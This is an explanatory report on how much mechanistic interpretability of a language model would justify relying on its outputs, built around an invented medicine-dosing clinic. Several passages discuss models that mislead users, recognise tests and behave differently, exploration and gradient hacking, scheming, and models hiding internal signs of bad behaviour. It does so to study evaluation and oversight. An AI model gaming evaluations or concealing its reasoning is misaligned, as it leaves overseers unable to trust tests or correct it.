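# How much mechanistic understanding of a language model would justify trusting its outputs

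## What it means to trust an output and to understand a network

A large language model is a computer program that computes which word is likely to come next in a text. People now use such programs to answer medical questions, write software and summarise contracts. To find out whether to rely on the results, they can test the model with questions whose answers they already know, or they can study how its weights and internal activity turn a question into an answer. The second approach is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much of this internal knowledge anyone needs before relying on a model's outputs, partly because the words "trust" and "understand" are vague.

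Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that the trust on which scientists depend holds only between agents who can take responsibility for their actions, so people can rely on an AI application but not trust it. This report uses "trust" in a weaker sense, in which trusting an output means relying on it with warrant. Warrant is whatever makes the reliance reasonable and not merely lucky. Someone who copies a figure from an untested program has no warrant for relying on it, even if the figure happens to be right.

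### Four claims behind one word

Take an invented clinic that uses a language model to work out medicine doses. A nurse types in a patient's weight and the name of a drug, and the model returns a number of milligrams. The patient is a child of 18 kilograms, the handbook gives 15 milligrams of the drug per kilogram, and the model returns 270. (The drug and all the figures are invented too.)

If the nurse trusts that output, she may be accepting any of four claims: that this answer is correct, that the model's answers are reliable on inputs like those tested, that they stay reliable on new kinds of input, and that the model is not misleading its users. Evidence that settles one of these claims may not settle the others.

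She can check this answer without knowing anything about the model, by opening the handbook and multiplying 18 by 15. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) makes the general point that when people can verify an output independently, the network's opacity does not matter for their knowledge. But checking takes time, and a clinic that reworks every dose by hand gains little from the model.

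The clinic will want to know whether answers are reliable on inputs like those tested. Pharmacists draw 2,000 past prescriptions at random, run the model on them and find that 1,990 of its doses agree with their own. If next month's patients resemble those in the sample, the clinic can expect about one wrong dose in 200. This is a behavioural test, meaning it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The nurse cannot tell from it whether the dose for the child in front of her is wrong. Some errors are also more serious than others. Duran, who defends judging algorithms by their reliability, discusses errors that are too rare to matter statistically but are still serious. One tenfold overdose in 2,000 prescriptions would be such an error.

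Now the clinic opens a ward for premature babies, some of them under a kilogram, and the test contained no babies. Will answers stay reliable on this new kind of input? Imagine two models with the same test score. One multiplies weight by the dose per kilogram; the other has stored the usual dose for each common weight. Both return 270 for the child of 18 kilograms. For a baby of 0.9 kilograms the first returns 13.5, and nobody can say in advance what the second returns. (Newborns clear many drugs differently from older children, so plain multiplication may be wrong as well, and a clinic that knew its model multiplied would have a reason to keep it off that ward.)

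Real models have the same problem as these two invented ones. Duede points out that training often yields many models that score equally well but behave very differently in use, and that unusual cases can be far more common in real data than a bell curve would suggest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites work on image-recognition models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The clinic should test its model on babies, but that wouldn't show how the model handles other kinds of input that haven't been tested. Any more general assurance would have to come from knowing how the model gets its answers.

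Whether the model is misleading its users is a separate question. Suppose the drug's name fits two products and the network's internal activity represents the ambiguity, but the reply gives a firm number with no warning. Or suppose the model is careful with doses only when the request looks like an exam. The pharmacists' test would miss this because it is itself an exam. A model can also mislead when its number is right, if the reply describes a multiplication but the network looked the answer up. To rule out such cases, someone would want to compare what the network represents with what it outputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count detecting deception from a model's internals among the field's open problems. They also raise the prior question of whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

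### How a language model arrives at an answer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the design by following a single token through the model. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the program splits text into. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the list through a series of layers. Some of these are attention layers, which fetch information from earlier tokens. For example, the word "bank" starts out ambiguous, but if "mud" and "fish" came before it, attention shifts its numbers towards the meaning "side of a river". Other layers, placed between the attention layers, work on each token's list separately. Every layer adds its result to the token's list. After the last layer,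 the model converts the list into a score for each token it knows, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a likely next token. Then it appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The model produces the clinic's "270 mg" this way, one token at a time.

The network's weights determine how strongly the numbers in one layer influence those in the next, and they are the same for every patient. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, so they differ between a child who weighs 18 kilograms and one who weighs 19.

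In an ordinary dosing program, a programmer would have written a line that multiplies the patient's weight by the dose per kilogram, and another programmer could find it. Nobody writes such a line for a language model. Developers write the training procedure, which produces the model's weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the weights start out random, the model predicts the next word in a piece of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Later training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, also adjusts the weights and adds no written rules. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that the work resembles growing a tomato plant, because a gardener waters and weeds without knowing how the plant works. Sharkey and colleagues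 write that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms their models learn, and that in almost all cases they do not understand them.

A developer can read every weight and record every activation in a network and still be unable to explain how it works. Correct answers do not reveal the method either. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. A person would add and then subtract twelve, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers through waves of different frequencies. The researchers recognised this method only in retrospect.

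### The parts of an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. On this practical definition, understanding comes in degrees. It also depends on finding the right parts. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of science, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a set of parts and activities and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour. In a language model, single neurons, the units whose activations make up a layer, are poor candidates for these parts, even though they are the obvious ones, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

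Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activations. If a layer has *n* neurons, its activations are *n* numbers, which define a point in *n*-dimensional space. The strength of the feature is the distance of that point along the feature's direction. If **a** is the list of activations and **d** is a direction of length one, the strength is the sum *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ. The standard example is a direction that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz report that it was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and that it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. In the clinic's model, one might hope to find a direction for "the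 patient is a child".

(The word has a second use that causes confusion. Williams and colleagues note that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the model that does the representing, and sometimes the thing in the world that it represents.)

A circuit is a set of connected network components that together produce a particular behaviour. In a dosing circuit, one component might pick out the weight, another might retrieve the dose per kilogram, and a third might combine them. Real circuits are less tidy. Quanta Magazine reports that some models follow different procedures for variations of one task, and that in some models many separate clusters of components do exactly the same job.

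Superposition is why single neurons make little sense. A model has to represent far more properties than a layer has neurons, which it can do if their directions overlap. In a layer with only two neurons, activations are points on a flat sheet. Two directions fit at right angles without interfering. Three fit at 120 degrees to one another, but they interfere. When the first feature is active at strength 1, the formula above gives −0.5 for each of the other two. The network can remove this interference by discarding negative values, but if two of the three features are active together, each registers at only half its strength. The arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together, and in text most pairs seldom do. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working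 hypothesis that later research may overturn. Much of the field's work still builds on it, including the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to separate the overlapping features into a long list.

These patterns could still accompany the model's behaviour without producing it. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they remove, replace or add to an activation and observe the output. When the Anthropic researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. In the clinic example, someone could record the activations that seem to represent the child's weight when it is 36 kilograms and copy them into the run for the 18-kilogram child. If the output changes from 270 to 540, those activations probably do represent the weight. The test isn't conclusive because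 networks can compensate for an intervention. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers switched off one part of a network and other parts took over its function.

### Readings, calibration and theory

People have long relied on instruments whose insides they could not explain, and philosophers of science have asked what justifies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes the digits on a display, which are a fact about the instrument, from the claim about the measured object that someone infers from them using assumptions. Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013) write in *Calibration* that without correct calibration, the outputs of a measuring apparatus are only marks with no definite physical meaning. The "270" on the nurse's screen is only a mark until something connects it to the right dose for the child.

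Calibration, or testing an instrument on cases whose answers are already known, is one way to justify trusting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a physicist with a new spectrometer might check that it reproduces the Balmer series, the familiar pattern of lines in hydrogen's light. Astronomers point their instruments at objects with well-known properties before turning to unknown ones. Calibration doesn't require knowing why the instrument works. Duede recalls that seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, and that people tested acidity with litmus for centuries before anyone knew about pH.

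The other way to justify trust in an instrument is to have a theory of how it works. Physicists believe what electron microscopes and radio telescopes show them partly because well-supported theories explain how both devices work. A theory also lets the user correct a reading. For example, a measuring rod lengthens in the heat, and an equation for thermal expansion gives the correction. A theory can also cover cases nobody has tested. Calibrating a mercury thermometer between 0 and 100 °C would not reveal that mercury freezes at about −39 °C.

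In practice scientists use both, along with anything else that helps. Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, observed that people kept believing what they saw through microscopes even after the physicist Ernst Abbe changed the theory of how microscopes worked by showing the importance of diffraction. One reason Hacking gave was that they had intervened, by staining a cell or injecting fluid into it, and had seen the change they expected.

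The pharmacists' 2,000 prescriptions serve as calibration, and a well-tested account of the model's dosing circuit would serve as a theory of the instrument. This comparison is useful but has two limits. First, Duede argues that people could rely on early telescopes without optical theory because a lawful physical process connected the instrument to the world and worked consistently within its tested limits. No such process connects a network's output to the patient; the output depends on a learned function whose principles nobody knows. He concludes that we cannot justify relying on these models in the way we justify relying on instruments that exploit a physical process, or on those, like computer simulations, that carry out a known procedure. Second, the clinic's model might mislead people in a way that a thermometer, even when wrong, cannot, so the usual checks on instruments were never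 meant to catch this.

People still disagree about how much theory of the instrument, if any, a user needs on top of calibration. One answer is that no theory is needed if the tested record is good enough. At the other extreme, full reverse engineering would have researchers account for everything the network computes, down to its weights. A more moderate answer requires knowing the algorithm, meaning the steps and representations by which the model does a task, but not how particular weights carry them out. Another requires a complete list of the features the model represents, so that none goes unseen. The last requires knowing only the mechanisms behind known failures, so that people can recognise or prevent those failures.

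## The view that tested reliability is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex London uses these cases to argue against a general demand that medical AI be explainable. Experience had shown that the drugs helped, which was enough for doctors to use them responsibly. If a clinic may give a patient a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, it is hard to see why the program that calculates the dose should have to meet a higher standard.

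London also points out that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only a series of clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers expected large doses of certain vitamins to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying at a higher rate than those who were not. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing deserves more confidence than an explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate program because its staff can follow the reasoning will misdiagnose more people.

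In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that those who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that the program does not discriminate. They could pursue those aims directly. For example, a clinic that suspects that its model underdoses girls can compare the doses it returns for girls and boys of the same weight, without looking inside. Sharkey and colleagues offer a practical definition of understanding as knowledge that lets people predict or control a network. This partly answers Krishnan's complaint about meaning, but it also supports her claim that people want interpretability for the sake of something else. It remains an open question whether outside tests can serve all the aims people have when they ask for interpretability.

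### Reliability without inspection

The most developed version of this view is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, worked it out for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than any person could check. On their account, a scientist is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to produce true results. They adapt Alvin Goldman's general theory of justification and borrow his example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine gives no reason to expect a second.

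Nobody has to open the machine, but somebody needs grounds for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek give four:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematics its designers intended, and validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers run several different models of the same thing and see where they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, although one of them had 5 to 10% more of the population affected.
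- **A history of successes and failures** with the techniques that went into the program.
- **Expert knowledge,** which they consider weak on its own.

These grounds apply unevenly to language models. Validation applies well, and the pharmacists do it when they compare the model's doses with their own. Verification mostly doesn't apply, because nobody wrote down the mathematics that the weights are supposed to carry out. Robustness analysis is harder to judge. The clinic could give each prescription to three language models, but models trained on much the same text may share their mistakes. Its second step is to look for the common structure that makes the models agree, and in language models that search would itself be mechanistic interpretability. Durán and Formanek don't require any single ground, so this doesn't refute them, but someone who never looks inside the models can do only the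 first step of robustness analysis.

The theory has since grown to cover machine learning, and under it a good score alone does not establish reliability. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.95 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Durán holds that nobody was justified in believing its classifications, because criminality is a social and legal category and no accepted body of knowledge connects it with the shape of a mouth. He therefore counts technical performance as only one kind of evidence for reliability. He also considers how well a program applies the knowledge of its field, and whether it has survived scrutiny by the people who would use it or be affected by its results.

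Emily Sullivan's work is often read as support for this view, though in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* she starts from a different question, which is when a model helps scientists understand the world. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of actors on a grid move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. The grid ends up segregated. People have run the model in various programming languages and with coins on a checkerboard, and the choice makes no difference to how well it helps us understand segregation. When Schelling introduced the model, its use for understanding segregation was limited because nobody had evidence that real people moved house for this reason. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding far more than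 opacity does.

Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* extends the point to neural networks by comparing one that recognises skin cancer in photographs with one said to recognise sexual orientation from faces. The two are about equally opaque, but the skin-cancer network offers more understanding because doctors already have good evidence connecting a mole's appearance with disease, while the supposed connection between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial.

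In the clinic, the corresponding link is the pharmacological evidence that the right dose rises with a child's weight, and nobody would find that evidence by studying the model's neurons. But Sullivan excuses ignorance of the implementation only where the details make no difference to the higher-level result. Whether a model multiplies or has stored the usual doses does matter in this sense, because the two kinds of model may give different answers for a baby of 0.9 kilograms. In a later restatement, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on matter as well as the link, so somebody has to find out what those features are. She also accepts that when an error would do more harm, people need more transparency about a model's inferences as well as more outside evidence. Her argument is a reason not to require tracing every neuron, but it gives much less support to the idea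 that a record of correct answers is enough.

### What 3,000 correct answers show

Suppose the clinic replaces its model. The pharmacists draw 3,000 new prescriptions at random, compare the model's doses with their own and find no errors. How often might the model still be wrong?

Let *p* be the probability that it gets a randomly chosen prescription wrong. It gets one right with probability 1 − *p* and, if the cases are independent, *n* in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a run becomes. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which a run without errors would happen only 5% of the time, and to treat that value as an upper bound:

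(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 3,000 tests the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. (Solving the equation without the approximation gives 0.0998%.)

People call this a 95% upper bound. It means that if the true error rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5 in 100 tests of this size would find no errors. It does not mean that the error rate is 0.1%, or that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower. The result is compatible with a model that never makes a mistake, but also with one that gets a dose wrong every ten days in a clinic that writes 100 prescriptions a day. If the pharmacists had found a single error, the bound would have been about 0.16%.

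This is good evidence that the model's answers are reliable on inputs like those tested, and it was gathered without any knowledge of how the model works. It also gives the nurse some reason to believe this answer, since answers of this kind are very rarely wrong, but she cannot tell from the record whether this child's dose is an exception.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is easy to violate. If the 3,000 prescriptions came from 300 patients with ten near-identical repeats each, a model that got the first right would very likely get the other nine right too, so the clinic would have closer to 300 tests and a bound of 1%. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacists' own answers are right and that use resembles the tests, with the same mix of patients, the same way of typing requests and the same version of the model. These assumptions can easily fail too.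 Even a random sample provides little evidence about groups that seldom appear in it. If only 30 of the 3,000 prescriptions were for children under five kilograms, the bound for those children would be nearly 10%.

Rare, serious errors are hard to test for even when both assumptions hold. The clinic might tolerate a slightly wrong dose once in 1,000 prescriptions but a tenfold overdose no more than once in a million. To establish the lower rate by testing, it would need three million prescriptions without a tenfold overdose. At a minute each, checking them would take one pharmacist 50,000 hours, or 25 working years. A computer could check them faster against a handbook, but no handbook exists for much of what people ask language models. Researchers have begun to estimate the rates of failures too rare to sample, but their methods require further assumptions.

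### When use departs from the tests

The ward for premature babies violates the assumption that new prescriptions resemble the tested ones. If one prescription in 50 comes from the ward and the model gets half of those wrong, these errors alone give the clinic an error rate of 1%, ten times the bound. The bound calculated from the 3,000 prescriptions would still be correct, but only for a clinic without the ward.

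Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It had a reputation for accuracy in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated its accuracy. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried the program, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Such failures are hard to anticipate when a model is opaque. *The Allure of Simplicity*, by Grote, treats this difficulty as one of the two main reasons to care about opacity in medicine, along with opacity's effect on how well doctors and machines make decisions together.

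Using a model for a new purpose can do as much damage as using it on new patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, rated people with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. The data did show this, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could safely go home would have sent away people who badly needed treatment. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

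London draws a different lesson from the same case. The network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a decision it hadn't been tested on. That seems right, but avoiding the mistake depends on somebody noticing that the new decision differs from the tested one. Doctors could spot the problem in this case because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone is much less likely to notice in time with a language model, because its uses keep changing and its shortcuts may involve things nobody thought to ask about. A record of reliable answers is therefore little reason to expect reliable answers on new kinds of input, unless there is some other reason to think that the method behind the old answers will work on the new ones.

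### When the model can recognise a test

Unlike a lithium tablet, which works the same way in a trial as at home, a language model may work differently in tests and in ordinary use. Its behaviour depends on the text it receives, and the text used in tests often differs from the text of ordinary use.

Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) explains what this means for behavioural tests. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it were trying to, from alignment evaluations, which test under what circumstances it would actually try. He thinks behavioural tests can measure capability well, because testers can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on the task they are testing. Suppose a model could work out doses but was holding back. The testers could collect dosing questions with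 known answers, train the model on some and test it on the rest. The training would reward correct answers, so it should stop the model from holding back.

Hubinger describes two ways this could fail. If the training works by trial and reward, a model might never attempt the behaviour that would earn the reward, leaving nothing to reinforce, which he calls exploration hacking. If the training uses ready-made examples, the model would have to influence how the training changes its weights, which is called gradient hacking. He expects gradient hacking to be too difficult until models are well beyond human ability, provided that nobody gives them direct access to their weights or a place to record commitments.

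The same method does not work for alignment. Once testers have trained a model to behave in some way, they can no longer observe how it would have behaved by default. They have to observe the trained model, and its behavior is good evidence only if the model is not gaming the test. More tests of the same kind can't establish that, because the model could game those too.

Hubinger doubts that testers can make their tests indistinguishable from real use for more advanced models, because some things are easier to check than to produce. He borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has been able to find. Anyone shown the two primes could confirm them with a single multiplication. A model could therefore behave well until it saw the primes, and no tester today could include them in a test. More simply,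 a model could assume that every request was a test until it saw strong evidence to the contrary.

This argument concerns a model that has something to hide and knows enough about its situation to hide it, and the clinic may reasonably doubt that its dosing program is such a model. But even without any intention to deceive, the statistics fail if training has made the model more careful with text that looks like an exam. The 3,000 tests bound only the error rate under test, which would then differ from the error rate in use. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, so recognising tests is no longer hypothetical.

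Hubinger wrote in 2023 that capability tests were mostly enough for the time being, because current models lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. For later models he wanted evaluations based on understanding their internals, though he admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure this.

### How a reliabilist can answer

Reliabilists can ask for more than a single round of tests. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) say that someone is justified in accepting a program's output as adequate for a task if, and only if, the program is reliable for that task. The evidence they would accept for reliability includes tests at outside institutions, separate results for different groups of patients, stress tests for foreseeable changes, rules for when not to use the program, and monitoring for as long as it is in use. On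 their view, reliability can also come in degrees. If errors accumulate, the program stops being reliable, and users are no longer justified in accepting its output.

The natural response is to widen the tests to include babies. The clinic can collect prescriptions from other hospitals' neonatal wards and run the model on them, but it can only add tests for changes it foresees.

The clinic can also restrict the dosing program to uses it has tested, rather than widen the tests, by having the software refuse any request for a child under five kilograms. London recommends something similar when he compares validated uses of an algorithm with the approved uses of a drug. A dosing program loses little from this restriction, which is probably wise. The restriction does not show that answers stay reliable on new kinds of input, but it means that the clinic no longer needs them to be. A general assistant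 would lose much more, because people value it for taking on requests that nobody planned for.

A clinic might also keep the nurse in charge and ask only that she and the model be reliable together. Ferrario and colleagues think this joint reliability is the right thing to assess. They also report a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, in which people working with an AI system often did better than people alone, but on average did not beat the better of the two working alone.

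Monitoring is the best answer to a model that recognises tests. The pharmacists could let the model work as usual and check five of its 100 prescriptions at the end of each day, chosen at random. Because they choose after the model has answered, its behaviour can't depend on which answers they will check. The checked prescriptions are then a random sample of the model's actual work, so the same arithmetic applies. But reaching the bound of 0.1% takes 600 days of checks without an error, and the count restarts with each new version of the model. Patients also take the medicine before anyone checks the dose. That may be tolerable for small errors, but a tenfold overdose can kill a child before the pharmacists find it.

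Even a perfect audit would give only limited support to the claim that the model is not misleading its users. The pharmacists can find wrong doses and plainly missing warnings. But if they checked only the numbers, they would approve every correct dose that came with a false explanation of how the model arrived at it.

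## Full reverse engineering of the model

On the most demanding view of trust, people should rely on a language model only once they can account for everything its weights do, including on inputs that no tester has thought of. An auditor with that understanding could follow every step from a nurse's request to the number on her screen, and would not have to rely on the model's own explanation of how it produced that number.

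Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of full reverse engineering, calling it ambitious mechanistic interpretability. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the post as a personal view. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly hopes for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more pragmatic work.

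Gao's argument starts from the fact that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The clinic's two invented models, which both return 270, are a harmless example. Programmers who look for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs learn a little from each run and easily form a wrong picture. When they use a debugger to stop the program and inspect its variables, they often discover several false assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding could similarly expose false assumptions about questions such as whether a model is scheming, that is, behaving well only until it has a chance to pursue some other goal.

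Gao also argues that people who know why a safeguard works can better predict when it will stop working. Suppose the clinic's model used to confuse milligrams with micrograms, and its developers trained it until the errors disappeared. The training may have corrected the conversion, or it may only have taught the model to avoid the word "microgram". Developers who don't know which happened can't tell whether the fault will come back when the clinic adds a new drug. Gao compares them to someone who repairs software by switching settings on and off until it runs. Knowing why a safeguard works matters more if future AI systems differ a lot from present ones, as Gao expects, because developers will then need to know which of their methods still apply.

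Another argument, made in a reply to the post, is that less ambitious methods usually reward models for hiding internal signs of bad behaviour, because developers look for such a sign and then select or train models that don't show it. Developers who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct that cause, which might also be harder for a model to hide. Gao doesn't promise that any of this will work, and concedes that fully understanding a neural network may be impossible.

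### When an explanation is complete

There is no agreed definition of full understanding. Hubinger points out in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that predicting a model's behavior isn't enough, because someone could make good predictions by training a second, similar model and watching what it does, without understanding either model any better. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test an explanation directly.

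One of the strictest is causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced in 2022. The idea is that if an explanation is right, it also implies which changes to the activations should make no difference. In the clinic, a researcher would proceed like this:

1. She writes down her explanation and matches its parts with parts of the network. For example, one group of activations carries the patient's weight, another carries the dose per kilogram, a later component multiplies them, and nothing else matters.
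2. She takes a prescription, such as the one for the child of 18 kilograms and the drug with 15 milligrams per kilogram.
3. She replaces the activations that supposedly carry the weight with activations recorded from another prescription for a patient of 18 kilograms, whatever the drug. She replaces the ones for the dose per kilogram with activations from a prescription for a different patient and a drug that also needs 15 milligrams per kilogram.
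4. She replaces everything that her explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from prescriptions picked at random.
5. She lets the model finish its answer, repeats the procedure for many prescriptions, and compares the model's performance with its usual performance.

If she is right, the model still returns 270. If the model also uses the patient's age, the random replacements will have introduced another patient's age, and some doses will be wrong. The explanation is better the more of the model's performance survives the replacements.

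Hubinger objects that a worthless explanation can pass causal scrubbing. If someone claims that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour, the researcher has nothing irrelevant to replace at random, so performance doesn't drop and the explanation gets a perfect score. In Hubinger's terms, causal scrubbing shows that the parts named in an explanation are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that they are all necessary.

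A reply to Hubinger describes two remedies that Redwood was trying. The researchers penalised explanations that used more of the model's internal dimensions, so that "everything matters" would score badly. They also required that an adversary be unable to change the outputs much by putting back parts that the explanation had left out. Without this rule, an explanation could look complete while leaving out two parts that cancel each other. Hubinger also raises the concern that causal scrubbing measures average performance over a chosen collection of inputs. An explanation that passes on ordinary prescriptions may still fail on those for premature babies, a weakness it would share with behavioural tests.

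Gao accepts that current measures have flaws but doesn't think they are what holds the field back. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time.

### Counting what remains surprising

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, defines an explanation differently. In its view, someone who can explain why a network performs well should be able to work out *how* well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. A very crude estimate needs no analysis. For example, one could estimate that a network choosing between ten numbers is right 10% of the time. If it is actually right 95% of the time, this estimate leaves almost all of its performance unexplained.

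ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to measure how much an estimate leaves unexplained. Jacob Hilton of ARC published a post on it in 2024. The method counts surprise in bits. Correctly calling one toss of a fair coin is worth one bit, and a coincidence with odds of 1 in 2ᵏ is worth *k* bits. While working out an explanation, researchers add bits each time they check a fact about the weights that could have been otherwise. They add more if the network's actual accuracy still surprises them once they have the explanation.

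They compare the total with the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, which is roughly a measure of how far training had to narrow down the possible weights. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than this. Simply working through every case would leave no surprise about the accuracy, but for any sizeable network the checks would add up to an enormous number of bits. Saying "everything matters" therefore no longer passes. (ARC doesn't require a proof; a stricter line of work, on compact proofs, does.)

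### A network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. In the family ARC has studied longest, the network reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. In the smallest case ARC works through, the list has two numbers, so the network has to point to the smaller one.

The network reads the numbers one at a time and has two neurons, A and B, which start at zero. At each step, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the new number and the previous values of both neurons, and becomes zero if the sum is negative. After the second number, the network computes a score for each position and picks the position with the higher score. It has ten weights in total, with two for the incoming number, four between the neurons and four for the scores.

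ARC also built a version by hand that never makes a mistake, and it shows the method most clearly. Call the two numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁. A first stores *x*₀ if *x*₀ is positive, and B stores −*x*₀ if *x*₀ is negative. When the second number arrives, A becomes *x*₁ − *x*₀ and B becomes *x*₀ − *x*₁, with any negative value replaced by zero. The score for the first position is A − B, and the score for the second is B − A. If the numbers are 3 and 5, A goes from 3 to 2 while B stays at zero. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

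Training produced weights that only approximate these. To explain why the trained network is nonetheless almost always right, ARC looks at Δ, the score for the second position minus the score for the first. Δ should be negative when *x*₁ is larger than *x*₀ and positive when it is smaller. Imagine every pair of numbers as a point on a flat sheet, with *x*₀ running across and *x*₁ running up. The network only forms weighted sums, with no constant terms, and replaces negative values with zero. The sheet therefore divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge Δ follows a single formula:

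Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive.

Four of the six wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal where *x*₀ = *x*₁, and in these, checking which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger is enough to show that Δ has the right sign. The other two wedges contain the diagonal, where the network has to switch answers. It switches in exactly the right place only if *a*₀ equals *a*₁. In the trained network, the two agree to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

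The network therefore switches along a line that is very slightly off the diagonal, and it is wrong about the points in between. In each of the two wedges the angle between the lines is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, so together the two slivers take up 1/2,048 of a radian. The full circle has 2π radians. ARC draws the test numbers from a bell curve that favours no direction on the sheet, so the share of errors is the slivers' share of the circle:

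1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. The surprise adds up as follows:

| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two wedges | 22 |
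| Total | 40 |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains given the explanation. ARC doesn't calculate how many bits of optimisation the training used, but it considers 40 plausible because training probably had to tune the coefficients until they were almost equal. On that basis, ARC is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network.

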